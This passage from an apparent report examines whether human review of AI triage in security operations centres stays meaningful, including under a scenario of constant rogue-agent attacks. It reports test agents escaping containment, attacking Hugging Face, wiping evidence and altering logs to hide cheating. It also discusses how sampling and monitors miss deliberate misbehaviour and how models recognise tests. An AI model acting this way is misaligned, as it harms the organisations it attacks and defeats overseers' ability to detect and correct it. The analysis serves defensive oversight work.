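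If the audit finds one missed attack, the limit rises because the 3 in the formula becomes about 4.7. One missed attack among 300 alerts is therefore compatible with an error rate of up to 1.6 percent, even if the reviewers make no mistakes.

The formula also assumes that reviewers are as good at catching the AI's real mistakes as they were at catching the errors used to measure d. If the AI and the reviewers both lack a certain log, for example, they could miss the same attacks, and a larger sample would not help. A single sample can also contain too few alerts of an uncommon type to reveal a problem with them. If only 1 percent of closed alerts concern administrators' accounts, a sample of 300 will contain about three of them. A SOC should draw a separate sample for the types of alert where a mistake would do the most damage.

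Audits could also help keep reviewers in practice. *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) proposes this for submarine crews who monitor cybersecurity alerts alongside other duties. The software would use data such as depth, nearby ships and recent maneuvers to estimate how busy the crew was, and would handle more alerts alone at busy times. It would save every decision it hid from the operator for a later audit, and the operator would periodically have to review a sample.

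Conklin and colleagues have not tested this on people. They describe their main claim, that data about the submarine can predict how well its crew reviews alerts, as a hypothesis. They also recognize that letting software handle more alerts could get operators into the habit of approving the rest without checking them. Forced review might not prevent this if the sample almost never contained a mistake, so it would probably work better if errors were planted in the sample.

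### Approval for actions that are hard to reverse

A SOC can also require human approval for fewer actions, which gives analysts more time to review each one. Suppose its software proposes 200 actions a day and only six are hard to reverse, such as wiping a server. An analyst who spends an eight-hour shift on approvals has 2.4 minutes per action when reviewing all 200. Reviewing only the six leaves 80 minutes for each, which is more than enough time to phone the server's owner.

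Some people who build such software support this idea. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, for example, recommends human review for high-impact decisions. The idea also fits Anthropic's finding that testers refused fewer dangerous commands after they had seen 50 or more requests. But Anthropic compared testers' responses within sessions, which doesn't show that someone who receives six requests a day will examine them carefully.

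It would make more sense to require human approval based on what the organization would lose if a mistake went unnoticed for a week than on whether the action can be undone. Anyone can reopen a closed alert, so a policy based only on reversibility would let software close every alert. If approval depended on the potential loss, closing an alert about an administrator's account might need it, while removing a suspicious file from one laptop might not.

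Small actions can also do harm when software repeats them many times. Deleting one shortcut is trivial, but Microsoft's faulty update deleted them across many organizations at once. A SOC could let software act alone up to a limit, such as ten disabled accounts an hour, and require approval for more. The limit would have to be high enough not to stop the software in the middle of a large attack.

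### AI as a second reviewer

Another AI could review every closed alert. The AI system in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* cost about 11 cents per alert. At that price, reviewing the 2,891 alerts that the AI closes each day in the earlier example would cost a little over $300, compared with about $12,000 for analysts paid $50 an hour to spend five minutes on each.

Asking an AI to check its own work can make its verdicts less accurate. One paper reports a test of five common ways of organizing an AI agent on 1,247 alerts, 225 of them from a simulated attack. All five used GPT-4.1 and could search the same logs. The best method missed 40.4 percent of the attack alerts. In two of the methods, the agent reviewed its own verdict with its earlier reasoning still in view. In one, the review corrected 16 mistakes but turned 79 correct verdicts into wrong ones. In the other, it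 corrected 25 mistakes and turned 132 correct verdicts into wrong ones.

The agents also tended to treat an empty search as proof that nothing was wrong. One agent dismissed 99 percent of attack alerts when its searches found no records, compared with 30 percent when at least one search found something. The agent may have searched for the wrong thing.

The researchers then built a system that divides the work. An investigator agent gathers evidence and proposes a verdict. A challenger looks for weaknesses in that verdict without seeing the investigator's reasoning, and a judge decides the case or asks for more evidence. The judge may close an alert only if there is positive evidence that it is harmless or the search was thorough enough. This system missed 3.1 percent of the attack alerts. It sent 230 alerts to analysts, about 95 more than the best of the original methods, and 84 of the additional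 alerts were real.

However, the separate review mainly reduced false alarms and did not find the missing attacks. The judge overturned 31 of the investigator's verdicts, all of them false alarms. In a smaller test on 300 alerts, the investigator alone caught 50 of 54 attack alerts, the same number as the full system. Adding the challenger and the judge reduced false alarms from five to one but used more than five times as much computing. The gain in detection therefore seems to come from better evidence gathering.

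The attack alerts also lacked variety, since all but five came from two kinds of website scanning. Of those five, the system missed all three about another kind of scanning and one of the two about an intruder gaining higher privileges, which a SOC would especially want to catch. Five alerts are too few to judge the system on, but the 3.1 percent may not hold for more varied attacks. GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, so newer models could do better.

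A second AI helps less if it makes the same mistakes as the first. The five original methods all missed the same 26 attack alerts. If their mistakes had been unrelated, they would have had about nine misses in common. In a test on a different simulated attack, the new system missed one alert because the investigator searched too narrowly and the challenger and the judge both accepted the incomplete evidence. A reviewer that ran its own searches might have found more evidence.

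AI reviewers may also trust reassuring information too readily. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, had language models look for security flaws in code using notes from an analysis tool. Some notes falsely listed a necessary safety check as present, while others falsely listed one as missing. The false assurances reduced detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points. The false warnings never significantly reduced accuracy, apparently because the models looked for the check and found it.

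Wrong benign verdicts also seemed to mislead analysts in Bono's trial more than wrong malicious ones did, although the difference was uncertain. If the same pattern holds for alerts, an AI reviewer would be weakest at finding attacks that other software has labeled harmless, which is the job a SOC most needs it for.

The models could often recognize a false assurance when asked to check it. In a separate check, one model refuted 76 percent of false assurances, about the same share as for false warnings. Showing it the results of such checks raised its accuracy on code with false assurances from 54 to 66 percent. For another model, the improvement was smaller and not statistically significant. Telling a model to treat the assurances as unproven claims worked well at first but did not produce a significant gain on new code. Having it decide before it saw the notes did little to protect it against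 false assurances.

A model can check a claim about code by reading the code, but the record that disproves a benign verdict on an alert may be in a log that nobody collected. Still, both papers support hiding the first AI's reasoning from the reviewer and having the reviewer check specific claims against the original records. Neither tested how analysts respond to the result. An analyst who knows that two AI systems agreed may be even less inclined to look for a mistake.

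### Laws that require human oversight

A SOC does not have to adopt any of these remedies unless a customer, insurer or law requires it to. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop the system.

Most SOC tools fall outside this rule. The Act treats safety components of critical infrastructure as high-risk, but according to ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 55 Classification of high-risk AI systems in critical infrastructure*, components intended solely for cybersecurity should not count as safety components. For example, under the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* guidance, AI that monitors an electricity grid's computer network and alerts staff to possible intrusions is not high-risk.

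The answer is less clear for software that can disconnect the equipment controlling the grid, because the system in the Commission's example only alerts staff and works separately from that equipment. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, ties the definition of a safety component to what the provider intends the component to do. A provider that describes its product purely as a security tool therefore has a good argument that Article 14 does not apply. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* notes that the cybersecurity exclusion concerns only critical infrastructure. A tool that also evaluates employees' behavior could fall under the Act's separate rules on employment.

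The requirement does not yet apply even to systems in these categories. The amendment moved the start date to December 2, 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

Extending such rules to SOCs might help less than expected. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) examined 41 policies and argued that people usually cannot do the oversight that the policies require. The policies can then make a flawed system look acceptable and shift the blame for its mistakes to the people assigned to catch them. In a SOC, a manager might buy an unreliable AI because analysts must approve its verdicts, then blame an analyst for approving a wrong one.

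One reply to Green's objection is that analysts in Bono's trial still found about half of the attacks that the AI had mislabeled. A rule that gave them more time or hid the AI's verdict might raise that share. The objection is strongest against rules that require only a reviewer's presence. Green proposes that agencies show evidence that their form of oversight works before they adopt an algorithm. A SOC could meet a similar requirement by reporting the share of planted errors its reviewers catch.

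Another reply is that refusing to use a flawed system can be worse than using it. A government office can often make decisions by hand instead, but the SOC with 3,000 alerts a day and three analysts would leave more than 2,700 of them unread each day if it turned its AI off. The SOC may be right to keep the AI even if its analysts are poor at catching the AI's mistakes. In that case, managers should judge the system by how many attacks it misses and not assume that the analysts' approval makes it safe.

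## Whether constant attacks by rogue AI agents would make human review a formality

The SOC with 3,000 alerts a day had enough analysts to open every alert that its AI flagged. But if thousands of rogue agents on the internet constantly attacked every organization they could reach, the SOC's AI might have to make hundreds of thousands of decisions a day, and analysts could examine only a small share of them. No one has seen attacks on this scale from agents that nobody controls, but parts of the scenario have already happened.

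### Agents that people direct and agents that nobody controls

AI agents that criminals or governments use to attack are not rogue in the sense used here, because someone chose the targets and can call off the attack. A SOC often can't tell these agents from rogue ones, since an agent trying stolen passwords sets off the same alerts either way. But the difference could affect how long attacks last. Criminals give up when an attack stops making money or when police arrest them, while an agent that nobody controls might continue until it ran out of computing power or someone found the machines it was using.

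In 2024, few attacks seemed to come from AI agents. *LLM Agent Honeypot* (2024) describes bait servers set up to look vulnerable and to detect language models among their visitors. The servers recorded 813,202 interactions, of which six may have come from AI agents, or about one in 135,000. The count includes only agents that found the servers and gave themselves away, so the true share may have been higher. The rest was presumably ordinary automated traffic, which has continued. Palisade Research's dashboard for the project now shows more than 16 million interactions.

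By February 2026, Bengio and colleagues could cite more evidence of AI in real cyberattacks, but they described criminals and state-linked groups using it to assist their operations. In November, Google's security researchers reported what they believe is the first attack that AI ran from beginning to end. According to *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026), the system compared widely used software before and after each security update, identified the flaw the update had fixed, wrote code to exploit it and ran that code against organizations that might not have updated yet. Hackers still directed the attack in a broad sense, since they set up the system and appear to have aimed it at French websites.

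The closest case to a rogue attack happened in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit security flaws. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents in these tests broke out of their isolated environment, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, without being told to. They were looking for solutions to the test, which has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved. The agents shared passwords and techniques on a message board they improvised on an internal server. OpenAI calls this the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking without authorization.

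These agents were out of control for days, but they were still on OpenAI's computers, so OpenAI could shut them down. *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) separates breaking in and breaking out, which have both happened, from full escape, which remains hypothetical. Constant rogue attacks would require something like full escape, because otherwise a developer could end the attacks by switching off its own machines.

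Experts disagree about how likely constant attacks by rogue AI agents are. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned in September 2026 that a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet within six to 12 months, according to ABC News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (2026). In the same article, Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from new technologies, says an agent could escape by renting computing power from a cloud provider or running on hardware without the owner's knowledge. He says it could then sustain itself by stealing money or hacking more machines.

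Other researchers in the article object to the word "rogue". Vishal Misra of Columbia University says that OpenAI's agents did what they had been trained to do and that the security around them was extremely lax. That is a good reason to expect that better containment would prevent many such attacks. The cause matters less to a SOC under attack, which has to respond however the agents escaped.

### Alerts that people read before the Hugging Face attack

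OpenAI's account is unusually useful because it includes what people decided about an early alert. On June 26, agents in the tests obtained administrator credentials for an internal server that supplied their software packages. The next day, a monitoring tool raised an alert about a port sweep, in which a program probes machines for a way in. Responders traced the sweep to the tests and found that agents were using the package server as a message board and as a route into other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the test run did not have to stop.

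The agents kept using the server until it crashed on July 4. Staff then discovered that someone or something had taken it over, so they took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the routes they had used. Tests resumed on July 7. A day later, agents reached the public internet through a different, previously unknown flaw. The alert that led OpenAI to stop the tests came on July 19, six days after the attack on Hugging Face had ended.

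In June, people read the alert, correctly identified its cause and had 11 days before the agents got out, so neither the number of alerts nor the speed of the agents explains their decision. They may have regarded the alert as a benign trigger because the tests were supposed to involve hacking, but OpenAI does not give their reasons. Stopping the June run might not have prevented the July attack, but OpenAI acknowledges that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

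As at the HSE, the reviewers had the warning but did not recognize how serious it was. More rogue agents would produce more such warnings, but reviewers can misjudge a warning even when it is the only one.

### Why review could become a formality

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that investigators of an attack on the company had a log of more than 17,000 events from the attacker. At five minutes per event, a person would need more than 1,400 hours to read it. Hugging Face used AI agents to analyze the log in hours, so the people who read the result were relying on an AI's account of what another AI had done. An organization that faced several such attacks a week would have little choice but to do the same.

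Attackers also move faster than they used to. Over a weekend, OpenAI's agents went from running code on one part of Hugging Face's system to administrator-level access across several groups of servers in under 13 hours. Hugging Face's AI triage flagged the intrusion, but the company has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day, which suggests that people learned of this intrusion too late. According to CyberInsider, Google investigated another case in which a criminal used a team of AI agents to build and launch a large password-stealing operation in less than six hours. SOCs have already let software act before a person approves, and faster attacks would give them a reason to do so more often.

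New kinds of attack would be harder to handle automatically. Otto reports that Google counted 22 zero-days, or flaws unknown to the software's maker, that attackers exploited in August 2026, up from an average of 11 a month earlier in the year and eight a month in 2025. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) attributes a measurable change in how fast flaws are found and exploited to AI. A system like Sophos's, which predicts what analysts would do based on how they handled similar alerts, has little basis for a prediction when an attack resembles nothing in its records. Analysts would have to investigate these cases themselves, and each would probably take much longer than five minutes.

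Attackers could also flood the alert queue on purpose. At $50 an hour, five minutes of an analyst's time costs a little over $4. If an agent could generate a convincing decoy for one cent, an attacker could spend $3 on 300 decoys that would take $1,250 of analyst time to review. The SOC might then let its AI close similar alerts without human review, and the attacker could hide a real intrusion among them.

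There is little evidence yet that AI agents deliberately flood defenders with activity to waste their time. Hugging Face says its analysis had to separate real damage from "decoy activity", but it does not say how much decoy activity there was or whether it was meant to waste anyone's time. Agents can also cause a flood unintentionally. After an update fixed two flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days. Most did not work and were probably AI-generated, but defenders had to check them to find that out.

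Under these conditions, a SOC could still require human approval long after reviewers had stopped checking requests properly. Anthropic's testers refused only about 5 percent of dangerous commands once they had seen 50 or more requests, and a SOC under constant attack could reach 50 in the first hour. Some people in the industry would rather remove the requirement. Aubley (2026), in *Autonomous AI Defense*, argues for letting AI detect and repair attacks at machine speed. TechTarget's *AI agent security must move beyond human-in-the-loop, experts say* (2026) argues more broadly that human approval is not always advisable for companies that will soon run thousands of AI agents. If they are right, openly removing some approvals would be more honest than keeping reviewers who approve requests without checking them.

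### Why people could keep meaningful control

Constant automated attacks are already normal. The supercomputing center in Illinois blocked millions of scans without anyone reviewing each one, and few people would say its staff had lost control of their network. A rule that blocks a thousand identical attempts can block a million with no extra work for analysts. If most rogue agents tried the same stolen passwords and known flaws, the number of agents would matter much less than the variety of their attacks.

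The 17,000 events also required far fewer than 17,000 human decisions, because all of them belonged to one attack. Once responders knew that an intruder was inside, they had to decide whether to close the flaw, rebuild the affected machines, replace the credentials and call the police, not whether each event was malicious. An AI that correctly groups events into incidents could leave people with a manageable number of important decisions even if attackers took millions of actions.

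AI triage that doesn't group events may not be enough. The AI in the earlier example flagged 2 percent of harmless alerts, which left three analysts with about 109 alerts a day to open. If a million alerts arrived instead of 3,000, the same AI would flag about 20,000 harmless ones. To keep that number below 300, it would have to flag fewer than 3 in 10,000 harmless alerts without missing more attacks.

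A SOC can set traps that cause very few false alarms, such as fake passwords left where only an intruder would look. No employee has a reason to use one, so an alert is almost certainly real and software can safely block the source. This avoids the base-rate problem because harmless activity rarely sets off the alert. *Cloak, Honey, Trap*, by Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky, presents traps designed specifically for AI attackers, including fake credentials that expose them and loops that waste their effort. These exploit weaknesses in language models, so a trap that works on one model may fail on its successor. Google's researchers also found that the AI tools they studied gave up stealth for speed and left conspicuous traces, which should make them easier to detect automatically.

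With routine attacks handled this way, people could concentrate on setting rules, such as which accounts the AI may disable on its own, how many machines it may isolate in an hour, and which actions always need a person. CovertSwarm, a security company, recommends a similar division for AI agents in general, in which software enforces routine limits at machine speed and people must approve destructive or consequential actions. An hour spent on a rule may achieve more than 12 five-minute reviews, because one good rule can prevent thousands of mistakes.

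Reviewing rules can become a formality too, and people are less likely to notice when it does. A manager can sign a policy once a year without reading it, just as an administrator can leave Microsoft's rules for closing alerts switched on without knowing they exist. People who set the rules also need to know how the AI behaves under them, so someone still has to examine individual decisions.

### What 300 checks a day can establish

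With 25 hours of reviewers' time each day, roughly what three analysts can provide, a SOC can review 300 of the AI's decisions at five minutes each. If the analysts choose those decisions at random and find no mistakes, the AI's error rate is probably no higher than about 1 percent, according to the sampling formula.

| AI decisions a day | Share that people examine | Wrong decisions a day at a 1% error rate |
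|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3% | 100 |
| 100,000 | 0.3% | 1,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.03% | 10,000 |

The limit stays at 1 percent in every row because it depends almost entirely on how many decisions people examine, not on how many the AI makes. Suppose a faulty update makes the AI get 5 percent of its decisions wrong. A sample of 300 would contain about 15 mistakes, whether the AI made 10,000 decisions that day or a million. Reviewers who caught only 54 percent of them, like the analysts in Bono's trial who saw misleading benign verdicts, would still find about eight and could switch the AI to a safer mode by the end of the day. Reviewing 300 of a million decisions, or 0.03 percent, would therefore be a real check on the system as a whole, even though it would look like a token effort to an auditor who considered only the share reviewed.

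A sample with no errors does not show that few attacks got through. If an automated defense makes a million decisions a day, it could make 10,000 mistakes a day and the reviewed sample could still contain none. Most of the mistakes might be trivial, such as blocking a harmless scanner. But if even one in a thousand of them let an intruder in, the SOC could suffer ten intrusions a day while its reports showed no errors.

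The SOC could combine samples from several days to get a tighter upper limit on the AI's error rate. To show that the AI makes no more than 100 mistakes in a million decisions, reviewers would have to examine about 30,000 decisions without finding a mistake. That would take 100 days, and by then the early checks would probably be out of date.

### Errors that sampling misses

Random sampling finds mistakes that are common and roughly independent of one another, but it could easily miss rare ones, as Anthropic's experience after the Hugging Face attack shows. McKerchar, writing on the website of the security company Sophos, says Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which one of its models could conceivably have reached the internet. It found three incidents in which the model had broken into an outside organization's real systems. The earliest dated from April and had gone unnoticed for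 months.

If each incident was confined to one run, a random sample of 300 runs would have had less than a 1 percent chance of including any of them. Anthropic would have had to sample about 89,000 runs for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. Reading that many at five minutes each would take about 7,400 hours, so a team of ordinary size would need software to narrow the search. The team would also need to know what to search for, which Anthropic did because OpenAI had just disclosed a similar problem.

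Errors are worse when attackers can target them. If the AI always closes a certain kind of alert, attackers can exploit that, just as they can exploit alerts that analysts ignore. Suppose an attacker needs only one wrongly closed alert a day. If the AI makes 10,000 decisions a day, reviewers have about a 60 percent chance of sampling at least one of these alerts within 30 days. If it makes a million a day, the chance is only about 10 percent within a year.

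Random checks are more likely to catch an attacker who sets off many alerts. If the AI wrongly closed a separate alert for each of the 17,000 events in the Hugging Face attack, even a 0.03 percent sample would include about five of them. A reviewer would still have to recognize that something was wrong from a single event out of context. Random checks therefore give attackers some reason to act quietly and slowly, which limits the damage they can do but also makes them harder to find.

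Even a large sample is not enough if reviewers can't recognize the mistakes in it. They might miss mistakes if the AI selects the evidence they see, or if the intruder has deleted the relevant records. Fortune (2026) reports that, in tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, agents running on Anthropic's Mythos model created fake profiles, attacked service providers and then wiped the evidence. A reviewer of such a case could follow every step of the procedure and correctly report that the remaining records showed nothing suspicious.

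The defensive AI might also misbehave deliberately, even if it isn't on the attackers' side. A triage AI trained to score well with an automated grader might learn that a convincing justification scores as well as a real investigation. OpenAI found a related problem in the models behind the Hugging Face attack. The models sometimes tried to erase or alter their own outputs and message logs to hide that they had cheated. None of the observed attempts to manipulate records of the models' actions changed what OpenAI's graders and monitors saw, and OpenAI found little evidence of attempts to deceive human reviewers.

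These findings are somewhat reassuring because they suggest that tampering can fail if the AI cannot write to the records reviewers use. The models' written reasoning also discussed the deception openly, so a monitor that read it could have caught them. But the models were trying to fool automated graders, and models that learned to target human reviewers might hide their intentions better.

A clean sample is particularly weak evidence against deliberate misbehavior because the AI could behave well on almost every case. If it made one harmful decision among 100,000 in a day, that decision would have a 99.7 percent chance of avoiding review, and a higher chance if the AI could predict which cases reviewers would choose. A SOC should therefore draw the sample only after the AI has made its decisions and hide the selection from it.

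Planted errors could help, but an AI might recognize them. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, which makes testing less reliable. An AI that recognized a planted attack as a test might handle it perfectly and still mishandle a real one. Using planted errors to test human reviewers avoids this problem, because people look for the errors and the AI doesn't have to know about the exercise.

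### Where the two cases depend on missing facts

The share of attacks that are new to the SOC makes a large difference to whether reviewers can keep up. If software can safely handle every familiar attack, people need to examine only the rest. With 300 reviews a day, they could examine all the unfamiliar attacks if these made up no more than 3 percent of 10,000 decisions, 0.3 percent of 100,000 or 0.03 percent of a million. Above that share, reviewers would have to skip some new attacks or spend less than five minutes on each. A new attack could easily take an hour to review. At that rate, reviewers could handle only 25 a day, and the limit at a million decisions would fall to 0.0025 percent.

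Google's count of zero-days does not measure this share, because it counts flaws, and attackers can use one flaw against thousands of organizations. It also leaves out attacks that combine familiar steps in a new way without using a new flaw. The first SOC to understand a new attack can warn the others, whose software may then be able to block it. Rogue agents would overwhelm reviewers only if they invented attacks faster than defenders could investigate them and share their findings. OpenAI's agents found several new flaws in a few weeks, but it is unknown whether thousands of agents would keep finding new ones or mostly rediscover the same ones.

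The software also has to recognize that an attack is new. If it classifies a new attack as a familiar harmless event with high confidence, the case will never reach the people who have time to investigate it. A low share of cases marked as unfamiliar could mean that new attacks were rare or that the software missed them.

The numbers in the table are easier to accept if the responses are reversible. A thousand wrong decisions a day would be a nuisance if each one blocked an outside address for ten minutes. If each one disabled an employee's account, the help desk would hear about it within the hour, and people could correct the mistakes without having reviewed the decisions in advance. Wrongly closed alerts are different because no one complains and the harm may be permanent. Hugging Face could replace its stolen credentials, but it could not take back the four private code repositories that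 the agents had downloaded.

A SOC could therefore handle a high volume of decisions by making most of the AI's actions temporary. It would still need people to decide on actions such as wiping servers, and other protection against missed attacks, such as limits on how much any one account can reach. McKerchar makes a similar argument about the Hugging Face attack, which Sophos's post treats mainly as a failure of containment that familiar security practices could have limited. Those practices reduce the harm from a wrong verdict, whether a person or an AI made it.

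Human review could also become a formality if reviewers have to rely on the AI they are checking to verify its verdicts. Vuksan (2026), in *Faster Isn't the Same as Right*, uses the 3CX breach to argue that AI agents need stronger evidence before they close alerts. 3CX ran the same scan twice and got the same wrong answer. A reviewer who asks the defensive AI to confirm its own verdict could repeat that mistake 300 times a day.

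Hugging Face had trouble getting an independent answer at short notice. Its investigators first tried to analyze the attack with leading commercial models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack code. The investigators then switched to an open-weight model, which anyone can download, and ran it on their own machines. Hugging Face advises other defenders to have such a model tested and ready before an attack. Using a second model would be a better check than relying on the first alone, although both could miss the same things, as the GPT-4.1 agents did.

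People can confirm some facts without relying on an AI's opinion. On July 20, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that OpenAI's agents had stored outside the company, and they contacted Hugging Face. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its own investigation, and its records contained the name of OpenAI's server. People at the two companies could therefore compare independent records to establish that they were investigating the same attack. An analyst who phones the employee in Chicago makes the same kind of check on a smaller scale. Constant attacks would leave time for only a few such checks, and the checks would be useful only if the SOC had kept records that neither the attackers nor its own AI could change.
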